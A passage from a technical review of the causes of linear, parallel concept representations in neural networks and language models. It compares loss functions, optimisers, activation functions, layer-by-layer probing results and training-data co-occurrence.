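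Each version also needs several random seeds. If parallelism has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, the difference between two versions' averages has a standard error of 0.04 with three seeds per version and 0.016 with 20.

The coding of the targets must also stay the same. Suppose a network learns the gender and royalty of king, queen, man and woman. With one output for each concept, the targets have no interaction part and their parallelism is 1. With one output for each word, the targets are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. King minus queen is then (1, −1, 0, 0) and man minus woman is (0, 0, 1, −1), which are perpendicular. If the four inputs are also perpendicular to one another, the final-value law of Yang and colleagues gives a parallelism of 1 for the first coding and 0 for the second, with the same squared-error loss. Language models have one output for each token, so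 comparing them with a squared-error network that has one output for each concept changes both the loss and the coding of the targets.

### What the two accounts take from the loss

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) distinguishes two effects of the softmax loss. Its theorem covers a model with fixed context embeddings, where gradient descent trains only the unembeddings. After the context "She is excellent at her role as a", the training text might continue with "doctor" or "lawyer" but never with "run". For the tokens that occur, gradient descent makes the differences between scores equal the log-odds in the text. No finite difference between the scores of "doctor" and "run" can match the text, because a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. The weights therefore keep growing, and their direction converges to one that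 maximises the margin between tokens that occur and tokens that don't.

The log-odds account relies on the finite part of this solution, and the gradient-descent account relies on the part that grows. The theorem requires that the model has enough dimensions to fit both parts, and it doesn't establish whether either part makes concept vectors parallel. Neither mechanism would operate in a model that predicts probabilities directly with a squared-error loss, because its scores would match the probabilities instead of their logarithms, and a probability of zero would need only a score of zero.

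### Linear representations without the softmax

Word vectors can have linear structure without training. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections*, a 2014 paper, built word vectors from random projections of co-occurrence data, without gradient descent. Since random projections roughly preserve angles, any analogies the method gets right must already be present in the co-occurrence data. Accuracy improved with more text and with longer vectors, up to about 1,000 dimensions. On one large collection of text, the method did worse than word2vec. The results support the co-occurrence account by showing that word statistics are enough for some linear structure, though training may add more.

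Networks with hidden layers provide stronger evidence, because there is a proof. In *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) considered a network with one hidden layer and one output for each yes-or-no concept, where the loss is the squared error plus a small penalty on the squared weights. They proved that, under conditions on the inputs, parallelism in the hidden layer is exactly 1 at every global minimum of the loss.

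The proof describes each neuron by its preactivations, the weighted sums it computes before applying the activation function, instead of by its weights. Wang and colleagues list each neuron's preactivations across all the training examples and calculate the smallest weights that could produce that list. The loss then depends only on how these lists are distributed among the neurons. It is a convex function of that distribution, so any distribution that meets the standard conditions for a minimum is a global minimum. For a ReLU network, solving those conditions leaves only a few kinds of neuron, each responding to one value of one concept.

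With gender and royalty, the four kinds of neuron respond to male, female, royal and common. Going from "queen" to "king", or from "woman" to "man", switches the female neurons off and the male neurons on. The two concept vectors are therefore identical.

A network with one neuron for each word would fit the labels equally well, but its concept vectors would be perpendicular. The weight penalty instead favours one neuron for each concept value. With four perpendicular inputs and an equal penalty on both layers, the smallest sum of squared weights that fits the labels is about 10.1 with one neuron per word and 8.8 with one per concept value. The theorem depends mostly on this fairly small difference, which in turn depends on the neurons having bias terms, constants added to their weighted sums. Without them, both sums would be 11.3.

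The conditions are restrictive. Every combination of concepts must be equally common. The inputs must be perpendicular, or the parts that match the labels must be at least as strong as the other parts. A ReLU network needs at least two neurons per concept, while the result for tanh, an S-shaped activation function, holds in the limit of a very wide layer. For networks with more layers, Wang and colleagues prove only that a solution with parallel concept vectors is a strict local minimum, so a better solution without them could exist. A language model meets almost none of these conditions, because some words are far more common than others and its targets are individual tokens.

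A theorem about minima does not guarantee that training reaches one, but in the simulations by Wang and colleagues, gradient descent brought parallelism close to 1. Johnston and Fusi had already found, in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, that networks develop parallel concept vectors when they learn several tasks at once, both with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning, where the network learns from rewards.

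Ri and colleagues found that a contrastive loss is enough to produce parallel lines in word vectors. But some contrastive losses are closely related to the softmax loss, so linear structure under them is weak evidence that the softmax is unnecessary. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) places supervised classification in the same family of models as contrastive predictive coding, which trains a network to pick out the true continuation of an input from a set of alternatives. Both compare inner products between two kinds of vector, and they differ mainly in whether the alternatives are a fixed list of labels or a sample. The squared-error results are much better evidence because they don't involve a softmax in any form.

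The log-odds and gradient-descent theorems still hold, but the squared-error proof shows that concept vectors can also become parallel without a softmax. Finding out which mechanism matters in a language model requires changing the loss while keeping everything else the same.

### Swapping only the loss

A brief literature search found no study that changes the loss alone and compares the parallelism of concept vectors. The closest is by Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, who replaced the usual loss with a "harmonic" one in several networks, including the language model GPT-2. The harmonic loss scores a token by its distance from the context's vector instead of by an inner product:

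p(y | x) is proportional to 1 / ‖f(x) − g(y)‖ⁿ, for a fixed power n.

The harmonic loss is a good replacement for testing the two accounts because it removes both mechanisms. The log-odds of two tokens are no longer a linear function of f(x), so the softmax identity fails. A token's probability can also reach 1 when the context's vector equals the token's vector, so the loss can reach its minimum without the vectors growing endlessly. If concept vectors were just as parallel under the harmonic loss as under the softmax loss, neither account would describe a necessary cause.

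Baek and colleagues report that the harmonic models had more interpretable representations and needed less data to generalise. This is suggestive, but interpretability covers more than parallelism, and the harmonic version changes both the loss and how the final layer computes scores. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026), which tries other measures of distance, describes research on the harmonic loss as limited in scope so far.

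Artificial data allow a cleaner swap of the loss. Suppose gender and royalty are independent, and each context either makes one value of a concept 90% likely or leaves the value open. After a context that makes "royal" and "male" each 90% likely, the probabilities are 0.81 for king, 0.09 for queen, 0.09 for man and 0.01 for woman. King is nine times as likely as queen, and man is nine times as likely as woman, so a softmax model has to learn the same difference in scores for both pairs. But the probabilities differ by 0.72 for king and queen and by only 0.08 for man and woman. A squared-error model that predicts probabilities directly has to learn these unequal differences, which adds an interaction part.

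We can calculate the size of the effect as in the earlier examples with nine contexts and four tokens. Starting from very small weights, and with at least four dimensions, the squared-error model should end with a parallelism of about 0.21 among its unembeddings, and the softmax model should end with a parallelism of 1. The linear-reader account gives no reason to expect a difference, since both models read their vectors through the same matrix multiplication. The gradient-descent account makes no prediction here because no token has a probability near zero.

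Some evidence already points the same way. Analogies work better in word vectors built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratios than in vectors built from the raw ratios. The model of Korchinski and colleagues explains this known result. However, the result concerns a table of word pairs, not the next token after a context. The proposed experiment would test a risky prediction of the log-odds account.

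### Changing the optimiser

In the artificial data of Jiang and colleagues, using Adam lowered parallelism only slightly, although the name "gradient-descent account" suggests that the result should depend on the optimiser. A small calculation suggests why the drop was small.

Suppose the embeddings of the male and female contexts are fixed at f₁ = (1.5, 0.5) and f₀ = (−1.5, −0.5). Gradient descent then moves the gender vector in the direction f₁ − f₀ = (3, 1). An optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which Adam resembles, moves it in the direction (1, 1) instead, about 27 degrees away, so the choice of optimiser changes how the network represents gender. But this optimiser also moves man minus woman in the direction (1, 1), so the two concept vectors still become parallel. High parallelism under Adam is therefore compatible with the account, but does not show that ordinary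 gradient descent has any special role.

Studies of a related property, neural collapse, do compare optimisers. In neural collapse, a network late in training maps all the examples of a class to nearly the same point and spaces the classes evenly. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, Adam and a sign-based method called Signum, with different amounts of weight decay. Its results do not carry over to parallelism. If king, queen, man and woman are four separate classes, complete collapse would put them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where king minus queen is perpendicular to man minus woman, so the parallelism would be 0.

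### Tanh networks and ReLU networks

The activation function has a clearer effect than the optimiser. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer that differed only in using tanh or ReLU. The inputs came from four randomly placed clusters, two for each label, and the loss was cross-entropy. They froze the output weights at +1 or −1 to simplify the analysis, after checking that training those weights gave essentially the same results. They averaged the results over 20 networks.

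Both kinds of network learned to separate the two labels. The tanh networks took on the geometry of the targets, with high parallelism, while the ReLU networks kept more of the geometry of the inputs. Alleman and colleagues also tried to read other groupings of the four clusters from the hidden layer, groupings that the networks had never learned. During training, these groupings became easier to read in ReLU networks and harder in tanh networks.

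This happens because gradient descent changes a neuron's weights in proportion to the slope of its activation function at each input. For example, a neuron that should respond to male words might have a preactivation of 2 for "king" and −0.5 for "man". ReLU has a slope of 1 at the first value and 0 at the second, so the neuron learns only from "king" and specialises in that word. Tanh has slopes of 0.07 and 0.79, so the neuron learns mostly from "man" and begins to respond to both words.

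If this explanation is right, tanh matters because it levels off at both ends. Alleman and colleagues tested this by capping ReLU at 1, so that it levelled off at the top as well. These networks behaved almost identically to tanh networks. Shifting ReLU sideways, so that it was linear around zero but still had no upper limit, had only a modest effect. This is a good control because it separates the effect of the function's shape around zero from the effect of its shape at the extremes.

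The contrast between tanh and ReLU also held with up to 32 clusters, with several labels, and in networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with the ten classes paired into five labels, the contrast favoured the same activation function but varied in size. When the clusters were positioned so that no straight boundary could separate the labels, neither activation function produced high parallelism in a single layer.

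These findings weaken the case for the gradient-descent account as a general explanation of hidden layers. The theorems of Jiang and colleagues assume that training can freely change the numbers in each embedding. In a real network, an embedding is the output of earlier layers, and the activation function limits what those layers can produce. A low value after a finite training run does not contradict the theorems, but they do not explain why networks with the same loss and data differ so consistently.

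### Why ReLU weakens parallelism

Yang and colleagues offered an explanation in 2026, using very wide networks with one hidden layer. They compared ReLU with erf, an S-shaped function much like tanh. For each, they drew a phase diagram showing the final parallelism for every combination of interaction strength in the inputs and in the targets. The erf diagram looks much like the one for a linear network, in which inputs and targets matter equally. In the ReLU diagram, the inputs matter more.

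The difference is clearest when the targets have no interaction part. A linear network then always ends with a parallelism of 1, but a ReLU network does so only if the interaction part of the inputs is no stronger than the concept's own part. The following values from their formula show this for the preactivations, assuming that both concepts are equally strong.

| Interaction strength relative to concept strength in the inputs (νx) | Parallelism of the inputs | Final parallelism, linear network | Final parallelism, ReLU network |
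|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.7 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 2.7 | −0.46 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 3.5 | −0.56 | 1 | 0 |

Perpendicular inputs have νx = 1, exactly on the boundary. This fits the proof by Wang and colleagues, in which the design with parallel concept vectors had only a slight advantage for such inputs. But it doesn't explain the main result of Alleman and colleagues, whose ReLU networks had lower parallelism even though randomly placed clusters are also close to perpendicular.

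A second result helps here. The attenuation law compares parallelism just before and just after the activation function, at any moment in training. Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide layers, both erf and ReLU multiply parallelism by a factor between 0 and 1. The activation function therefore can't increase positive parallelism and usually reduces it. A single neuron that adds gender and royalty shows how this happens:

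| | King | Queen | Man | Woman | King − queen | Man − woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the activation function | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| After ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| After tanh | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | −0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

ReLU removes the difference between "man" and "woman" because both fall in its flat region. Tanh treats positive and negative values alike, so the two differences stay equal. In a wide layer where gender and royalty are equally strong and the preactivations are perfectly parallel, the formula gives a parallelism of 0.47 after ReLU and 1 after erf. The capped ReLU also fits this pattern, because it acts as an on–off switch when its preactivations are large. The concept with the larger weight then determines on its own whether the switch is on, so the concepts do not interact.

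The law therefore explains the difference between tanh and ReLU well, but this explanation is post hoc because Yang and colleagues already knew of the difference.

The attenuation law is also compatible with the proof by Wang and colleagues, in which a ReLU layer has a parallelism of exactly 1 after the activation function, because the two results make different assumptions about the neurons. The law assumes that preactivations follow a normal distribution across the layer, so ReLU sets many negative values to zero. In the proof, each neuron at the optimum has specialised in one concept value and has no negative preactivations, so ReLU changes nothing. How much parallelism a trained network loses to ReLU should therefore depend on how far its neurons have specialised.

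### Removing the activation function from trained models

The attenuation law implies that removing an activation function should make concept vectors more parallel. Yang and colleagues tested this on two trained models, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. Both are transformers, and each of their blocks contains a small feed-forward network that uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. They measured parallelism after one block with the model running normally, then replaced GELU in that block with the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged, and measured again. In Gemma 4, where GELU is part of a more complicated gate, they made only the non-linear part linear.

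In DINOv3, they measured the direction for cube against sphere using 4,000 rendered images. Removing GELU raised the parallelism or left it unchanged at each of the 24 blocks. In Gemma 4, they changed only the last of 35 blocks. They studied 18 bilingual concepts, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre". They also trained a linear probe to tell the two languages apart, using 40 of the pairs for training and the other 40 for testing.

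| Gemma 4, average over 18 concepts | With GELU | Without GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelism | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Probe accuracy on new word pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% |

Parallelism rose for all 18 concepts. The probe did at least as well as before on 17 of them and got one more word wrong on the other, French and Spanish. Overall, it classified about 13 more words correctly out of 1,440. The effect on parallelism is far more convincing than the effect on accuracy, although the 18 concepts are not independent tests, since 15 of them involve English.

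The test was moderately risky. Yang and colleagues present the direction of the effect as a prediction of their law. That prediction could easily have failed, because removing part of a trained network usually does damage. The models are also very different from the networks in the proof, which covers erf and ReLU but not GELU. The other four accounts make no prediction about the outcome. But the law did not predict the size of the increase, so any rise would have counted as a success.

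The experiment also lacks a control for the size of the block's output. GELU suppresses negative values and the identity function lets them through, so the modified block probably adds a larger vector to the model's internal state. If that vector encodes language more consistently than the rest of the state, parallelism would rise for a reason unrelated to attenuation. Keeping GELU and enlarging the block's output by the same amount would test this.

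Even with that control, the result would only be about what weakens linear representations, because the experiment involves no training. The concept vectors in Gemma 4 already had an average cosine of 0.207 with GELU, many times what random directions would give, and the attenuation law does not explain how that shared direction arose. Testing how the learning-dynamics account explains its origin would require training matched language models with different activation functions and tracking how parallel their concept vectors are from the start of training.

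## Which layers hold the most linear representations

The softmax theorems apply only to the final layer of a language model, but probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

### Layer profiles in language models

Evidence for a peak in the middle layers comes from studies of several concepts. According to Lee and colleagues, probe accuracy and steering for sentiment and toxic language peak in the middle layers and then decline. Probes for the location of places and the release dates of books improve until about halfway through the network and then level off. Kim and colleagues (2025) got their best results for political perspective in the middle layers. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested truthfulness, sycophancy and four other behaviours in a 28-layer model, where both probes and steering worked best at layer 15.

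Other probing studies find different profiles across layers. The table below draws on *AdaptiveK* (2025), *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026).

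| Concept | Model | Probe results by layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of a text | Gemma-2-2B, 26 layers | Correlation of 0.77 at layer 4, 0.81 at layer 22 and 0.80 at layer 24 | *AdaptiveK* |
| Political leaning | LLaMA-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Accuracy of 0.90 at layer 30; above 0.80 also in layers 11, 13 and 26–31 | *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* |
| Type of task | GPT-2-medium | Accuracy rises to nearly 90% in the final layers | *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* |
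| Identity of a token | Several language models | Best in the earliest layers, worst around the middle | *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* |
| Pitch of a voice | Audio language model, 48 layers | Best early; R² of 0.46 at layer 24 and 0.24 at layer 48 | *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* |
| Speech sound | The same audio model | Best in the middle | *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* |

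Which layers represent a concept most linearly depends on the concept. Properties of the raw input, such as pitch or the identity of a token, tend to be easiest to read in early layers. More abstract properties become readable only after several layers have computed them.

A decline near the end of the network is common but not universal. *Where meaning lives* (2026) found that final layers were rarely the best place to read psycholinguistic features of words. It cautions that the information may still be there in a form a linear probe cannot easily read.

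Comparing the best of many layers with a single fixed layer can also exaggerate a peak. *Layer by Layer* (2025) made this comparison for text embeddings and found that some intermediate layer beat the final layer on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. If all 30 layers of a model were equally good and each measurement had an independent error of one percentage point, the best-scoring layer would still beat the final one by about two points on average. This bias could explain the smallest gains, but not the largest.

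Steering studies often test only a model's middle layers. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception, and used nearly all of them to steer three models. Steering worked across a broad range of layers, but they tried only the middle third of each model, so the result cannot show that the middle layers work best.

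Steering results also depend on how many layers follow the chosen one. A vector added near the end has few layers left to act through, even if the representation there is highly linear. Steering can also work when decoders cannot read the representation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined 72 combinations of model and task. In five of them, steering changed the model's answers even though no decoder, including a small non-linear network, could read the answer from the internal vectors.

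### Probe accuracy and parallelism can have different profiles

Probe accuracy and parallelism can peak in different layers. When a probe is moved to a new context, its error depends on the parallelism α, the length L of the concept vector and the noise σ. Suppose α rises from 0.4 in a middle layer to 0.6 in a late one, while L/σ falls from 6 to 3. The probe's error then rises from 12% to 18%, even though the late layer is more linear. Accuracy could therefore peak in the middle layers only because concept vectors are longest there relative to the noise.

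Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave Llama and Qwen models a task with four nonsense words, each with the correct answer "left" or "right". Occasionally, all the correct answers switched without warning. A model that inferred the switch from one mistake could then answer correctly for the other words. The concept of interest was which of the two sets of answers currently applied.

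In sessions where the models made this inference, a linear probe identified the current set with 86% accuracy, but the set's parallelism across words was only 0.50. For the identity of the word itself, probe accuracy was 99% and parallelism was 0.97. Both measures for the current set peaked in the top third of the network, at 92% and 0.53, rather than in the middle, so their profiles across layers had a similar shape. Zeng and Wang left out the last layer, so either measure could still drop there.

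The difference between English and French gave a very different profile. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) compared 30 English sentences with their French counterparts. The average cosine between the 30 difference vectors was highest at layer 1, fell steadily through the middle layers, partly recovered at layers 22–25, and dropped again at layer 31. Each difference came from a single pair of sentences, so some of the decline may reflect sentence-specific details added by the middle layers.

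Averaging over many texts reduces this problem. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over 200 stories per language on each side of a concept. In the middle layers they measured, the vectors from Mandarin stories differed from those in four other languages by only 9–12% of the concept vector's length, which implies a parallelism of about 0.99. Parallelism is therefore hard to compare across layers unless every layer's vectors come from enough examples to average out the noise.

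Researchers also need to compute parallelism separately at each layer, because the directions change with depth. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared each steering direction with its counterparts at other layers in four models. The cosine was typically about 0.5 between layers two apart and close to chance between layers eight apart. So even if the softmax theorems explain a direction in the final layer, they do not explain the one a probe finds eight layers earlier.

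### Testing the linear-reader account

According to the linear-reader account, a layer should contain linear representations if a matrix multiplication reads it. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running vector. Every later block begins by multiplying that vector by its own matrices, usually after normalisation, and the unembedding does the same at the end. Every layer therefore has a linear reader, so the account predicts linear representations everywhere and is equally consistent with their being clearest in early, middle or late layers. An ordinary transformer also has no layer without a linear reader to serve as a control.

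A more specific version could predict that a concept's direction becomes clear once some block has computed the concept and fades after the last block that uses it. This would produce a peak in the middle layers for many concepts, but that peak is already known, so it would not be a new prediction. Researchers could test this version by removing a concept from one layer at a time to find the last layer where the removal changes the model's predictions. Parallelism should start to fall soon after that layer.

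In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) tried to turn the account into a theorem. They assume that a linear reader can decode the feature, meaning that some fixed vector w gives the feature's value as w·h(x) for every context x, where h(x) is the internal vector. They conclude that the relevant information lies in a subspace that is the same in every context. But the assumption already contains most of this conclusion, because w is a perfect linear probe.

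The theorem also doesn't show that the concept vectors are parallel, since a perfect linear probe can exist even when they are perpendicular, as in the earlier four-word example.

In a more informative experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear unembedding with a small non-linear network. This non-linear head reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same internal vectors reached only about 20%. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on modular arithmetic arrange the numbers in a circle, but this one did not. With some other random seeds, the circle did form and the linear probe succeeded too.

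A non-linear head allows a non-linear representation but does not require one. With a linear head, the answer must be linearly readable from the last layer, because the unembedding is itself a linear probe. If the network answers 95% of problems correctly, a linear probe on that layer can too, but this does not guarantee parallelism.

The result is also a problem for the original linear-reader account. The non-linear head starts with a matrix multiplication, just as the blocks in the middle of a transformer do. If that were enough to make a feature linear, the probe should have succeeded. A defender could reply that the head's first layer reads other features, which are linear, but this can only be tested if someone names those features in advance.

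The experiment that Saurez and colleagues present as a test of Jiang and colleagues' gradient-descent theory does not contradict it. Jiang and colleagues' theorem concerns the vector that goes directly into the softmax, which in this network is inside the non-linear head, but Saurez and colleagues probed an earlier vector.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a small example in which neurons use features that a linear probe recovers poorly. A single number, h = x₁ − x₂, stores two independent yes-or-no features. One neuron computes ReLU(h) and another computes ReLU(−h), and together they recover both features unless both are active at once. If each feature is active 5% of the time, the neurons explain about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains only 50%. Parallelism is still exactly 1, because switching on x₁ always adds 1 to h. A middle layer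 can therefore have perfectly parallel concept vectors even if linear probes do poorly there.

Baek and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained with the softmax loss and with the distance-based harmonic loss. They took pairs of related words, such as "jump" and "jumped", and measured how closely the vectors for two pairs formed a parallelogram. The harmonic model came closer on all 12 relations, so concept vectors can be roughly parallel even when the output layer doesn't use inner products.

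This comparison has several weaknesses. The harmonic model's peak learning rate was ten times higher, and the parallelogram test used only the two main components of the embeddings. The harmonic model also kept some linear readers, since its output vectors were also its input embeddings, which the first block multiplies by matrices. The distance-based reader is itself partly linear, because the points at equal distance from two tokens form a flat boundary, like that of a linear classifier.

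The comparison of activation functions by Alleman and colleagues is also a test with frozen readers. Their tanh and ReLU networks had the same kind of linear reader but differed in how parallel their concept vectors were, so a linear reader is not enough to make the vectors parallel.

Researchers could test whether linear representations require a linear reader by training matched networks with linear and non-linear heads, using the same seeds and artificial data with known concepts. The linear-reader account predicts lower parallelism with the non-linear head. The co-occurrence account attributes the geometry to the data, so it gives no reason to expect a difference.

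Some evidence also supports Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that parallel directions are useful to a network. Zeng and Wang trained models to make their concept vectors parallel, without training them to predict text from the task. The share of sessions in which the models inferred a switch rose from 16% to 43%. Applying this training to the top third of the layers raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for the bottom third. However, the training used labels for the current set of answers, so the models may have benefited from the labels as well as the parallel directions. Even if parallel directions clearly helped, that would not show that ordinary training produces them for that reason.

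### How parallelism should change with depth

The learning-dynamics account gives a formula for parallelism at each layer. Yang and colleagues consider a deep linear network in which every layer strengthens a given part of the representation by the same factor. If the factor for the interaction part is smaller than the factor for the concept's own part, their ratio ν shrinks by a constant proportion at each layer. Since parallelism is α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), its inverse hyperbolic tangent is

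arctanh α = −½ ln ν,

which changes by equal steps from layer to layer. For layer ℓ of L hidden layers, this gives the layer law:

arctanh α(ℓ) = (1 − ℓ/L)·arctanh α(input) + (ℓ/L)·arctanh α(L).

The layer law holds throughout training. At the end of training, the targets lie one more equal step beyond the last hidden layer, which gives the depth law:

arctanh α(L) = [arctanh α(input) + L·arctanh α(target)] / (L + 1).

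With one hidden layer, this is the final-value law, which gave 0.82 in the earlier example with an input parallelism of 0.6 and a target parallelism of 0.923. With four hidden layers, each step multiplies ν by 0.69, and the final layer reaches 0.89:

| Position | ν | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.250 | 0.60 |
| Layer 1 | 0.173 | 0.70 |
| Layer 2 | 0.120 | 0.79 |
| Layer 3 | 0.083 | 0.85 |
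| Layer 4 | 0.058 | 0.89 |
| Targets | 0.040 | 0.92 |

Adding layers brings the final layer closer to the targets but never past them. If the targets are less parallel than the inputs, parallelism falls with depth instead of rising. The law rules out a peak in parallelism in the middle layers, so one reliable peak there would refute it for that network.

### Image networks and the visual cortex

Yang and colleagues tested whether parallelism rises or falls with depth in their small ResNets, which had two, four, six or eight blocks, using targets with a parallelism of 0.6. Averaged over 20 seeds, parallelism in the final layer rose with the number of blocks. In the eight-block networks, it also rose from block to block.

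This was a fairly risky test because the other accounts do not predict the result and the networks violate several of the theory's assumptions. But the agreement is only qualitative. A stricter test would compare the values at each block with the equal steps the layer law predicts.

In DINOv3, parallelism for cube versus sphere also increased with depth. This is weaker evidence because DINOv3 learned without shape labels, and nobody measured how parallel its training targets were. If parallelism had fallen, the result could still have fit the theory, assuming the targets were less parallel.

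For the comparison with the brain, Yang and colleagues used recordings from two macaques. They compared V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, with IT, a later one, using 88 recording sites from each area to make the comparison fair. They used pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals, which differ in whether they are natural and whether they have limbs or legs. Parallelism was about 0.68 higher in IT than in V4 for both concepts.

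They also trained probes in one context and tested them in the other, for example training a limb detector on tables and boats and testing it on animals and fruits. Accuracy for limbs was 60% in IT and 37% in V4, and accuracy for naturalness was 66% in IT and 39% in V4. The V4 results are below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the concept vectors there pointed in partly opposite directions in the two contexts.

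The difference in parallelism between the two areas is large, but comparing two areas can show only whether parallelism rises or falls, not whether it changes in equal steps. Lindsey and Issa had reported in 2024 that IT separates different properties of an image more than V4 does, so a rise in parallelism was fairly likely even without the theory.

### Whether noisy targets can explain language models

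The middle peak in language models comes from probing and steering results, while the layer law concerns parallelism. The rise that Zeng and Wang found fits the law, at least when layers are coarsely divided into three groups. The English–French profile does not fit, because parallelism fell, partly recovered and fell again. Yang and colleagues' GELU-removal test measured parallelism in Gemma 4 only at the final layer, so it doesn't show how parallelism changes across layers.

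If careful measurements showed that parallelism peaks in the middle layers, one might argue that noisy next-token targets reduce it in the last layers, since these targets can have a considerable interaction part, as Yang and colleagues note.

Noisy targets alone cannot produce a peak under the layer law, because less parallel targets only make parallelism fall more steeply from layer to layer. For example, with four layers again, an input parallelism of 0.6 and a target parallelism of 0, parallelism falls to 0.50, 0.39, 0.27 and 0.14 across the layers. The target parallelism is 0 for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" when each word has its own output.

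The theory could fit a peak only if different layers strengthened the same part by different factors. But with a separate factor for each layer, the formula could fit any profile, so choosing the factors after seeing the peak would make the layer law harder to test.

Another problem with the noise explanation is that random variation in which token comes next averages out over many examples, so in a large body of text the interaction part would come mainly from the underlying probabilities. Researchers could test the noise explanation by training two matched models, one on sampled tokens and the other on a larger model's full next-token probabilities. If sampling noise causes a late decline in parallelism, the decline should be smaller in the second model. If interactions in the probabilities cause it, the decline should appear in both models and be largest for the concepts whose probabilities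 interact most.

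## Whether frequency in the training text predicts linearity

A language model can correctly state two kinds of fact but represent only one of them linearly. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. For countries and their capitals, a linear map applied to the country's vector matched the model's answer about 85% of the time. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method tested matched the model's answer more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. GPT-J learned both relations with the same loss, optimiser and architecture, so those alone cannot explain the difference.

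### Linear relational embeddings

The map in these experiments is a linear relational embedding, a matrix W and a constant vector b that take a subject's vector s to its object's vector o:

o ≈ W·s + b.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the subject is France and the object is Paris. The vector s comes from the subject's last token at an earlier layer. The vector o comes from the last layer, where the model predicts the first token of "Paris".

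Hernandez and colleagues did not train W, since a trained matrix of this size could fit almost any small set of facts. They measured the Jacobian instead, which records how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. They did this for eight example subjects and averaged the results. If F is the model's own computation from s to o, and Jᵢ is its Jacobian at example sᵢ, the map is

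o ≈ average over i of [F(sᵢ) + β·Jᵢ·(s − sᵢ)].

The factor β, 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for the Jacobian's tendency to underestimate how much o changes between subjects.

Two scores measure the quality of the map. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the model predict the same first token. Causality measures whether researchers can use the map to control the model's answer. For example, they invert the map to find the change in s that should make the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris" for France, apply that change, and check the answer. Across four phrasings of the capital question, faithfulness was 0.84–0.87 and causality was 0.92–0.94.

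A map can fit well even when the concept vectors are not parallel. Suppose France is (1, 0), Paris is (0, 2), Italy is (0, 1) and Rome is (2, 0). Swapping the two coordinates and doubling them maps both countries exactly to their capitals. But Paris minus France is (−1, 2) and Rome minus Italy is (2, −1), which have a cosine of −0.8. If the difference were the same for every pair, W could leave s unchanged and the map would only need to add b. Hernandez and colleagues tried that simpler map and found it much less faithful. The frequency results therefore concern a looser kind of linearity than the theorems about parallelism do.

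### The correlation with co-occurrence

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) proposed that a relation becomes linear when its subjects and objects appear together often enough in the training text. They tested about two dozen factual relations from the same dataset in GPT-J and in the one- and seven-billion-parameter OLMo models. OLMo's developers publish its training text and copies of the models saved throughout training. Merullo and colleagues used copies trained on between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens.

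For OLMo, the researchers reconstructed the training batches and searched them for 10,000 terms. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, whether or not the text stated the fact linking them. For GPT-J, they could only count co-occurrences within whole documents, but the two methods gave very similar totals for OLMo.

Causality correlated with the average co-occurrence count at r = 0.82, and less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59). Merullo and colleagues preferred causality to faithfulness because a model early in training may predict the same token for everything, and a map that does the same would look faithful. However, their main version of causality is lenient because it doesn't require the edited model to rank the new answer first.

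They also report the average co-occurrence count above which mean causality exceeds 0.9:

| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

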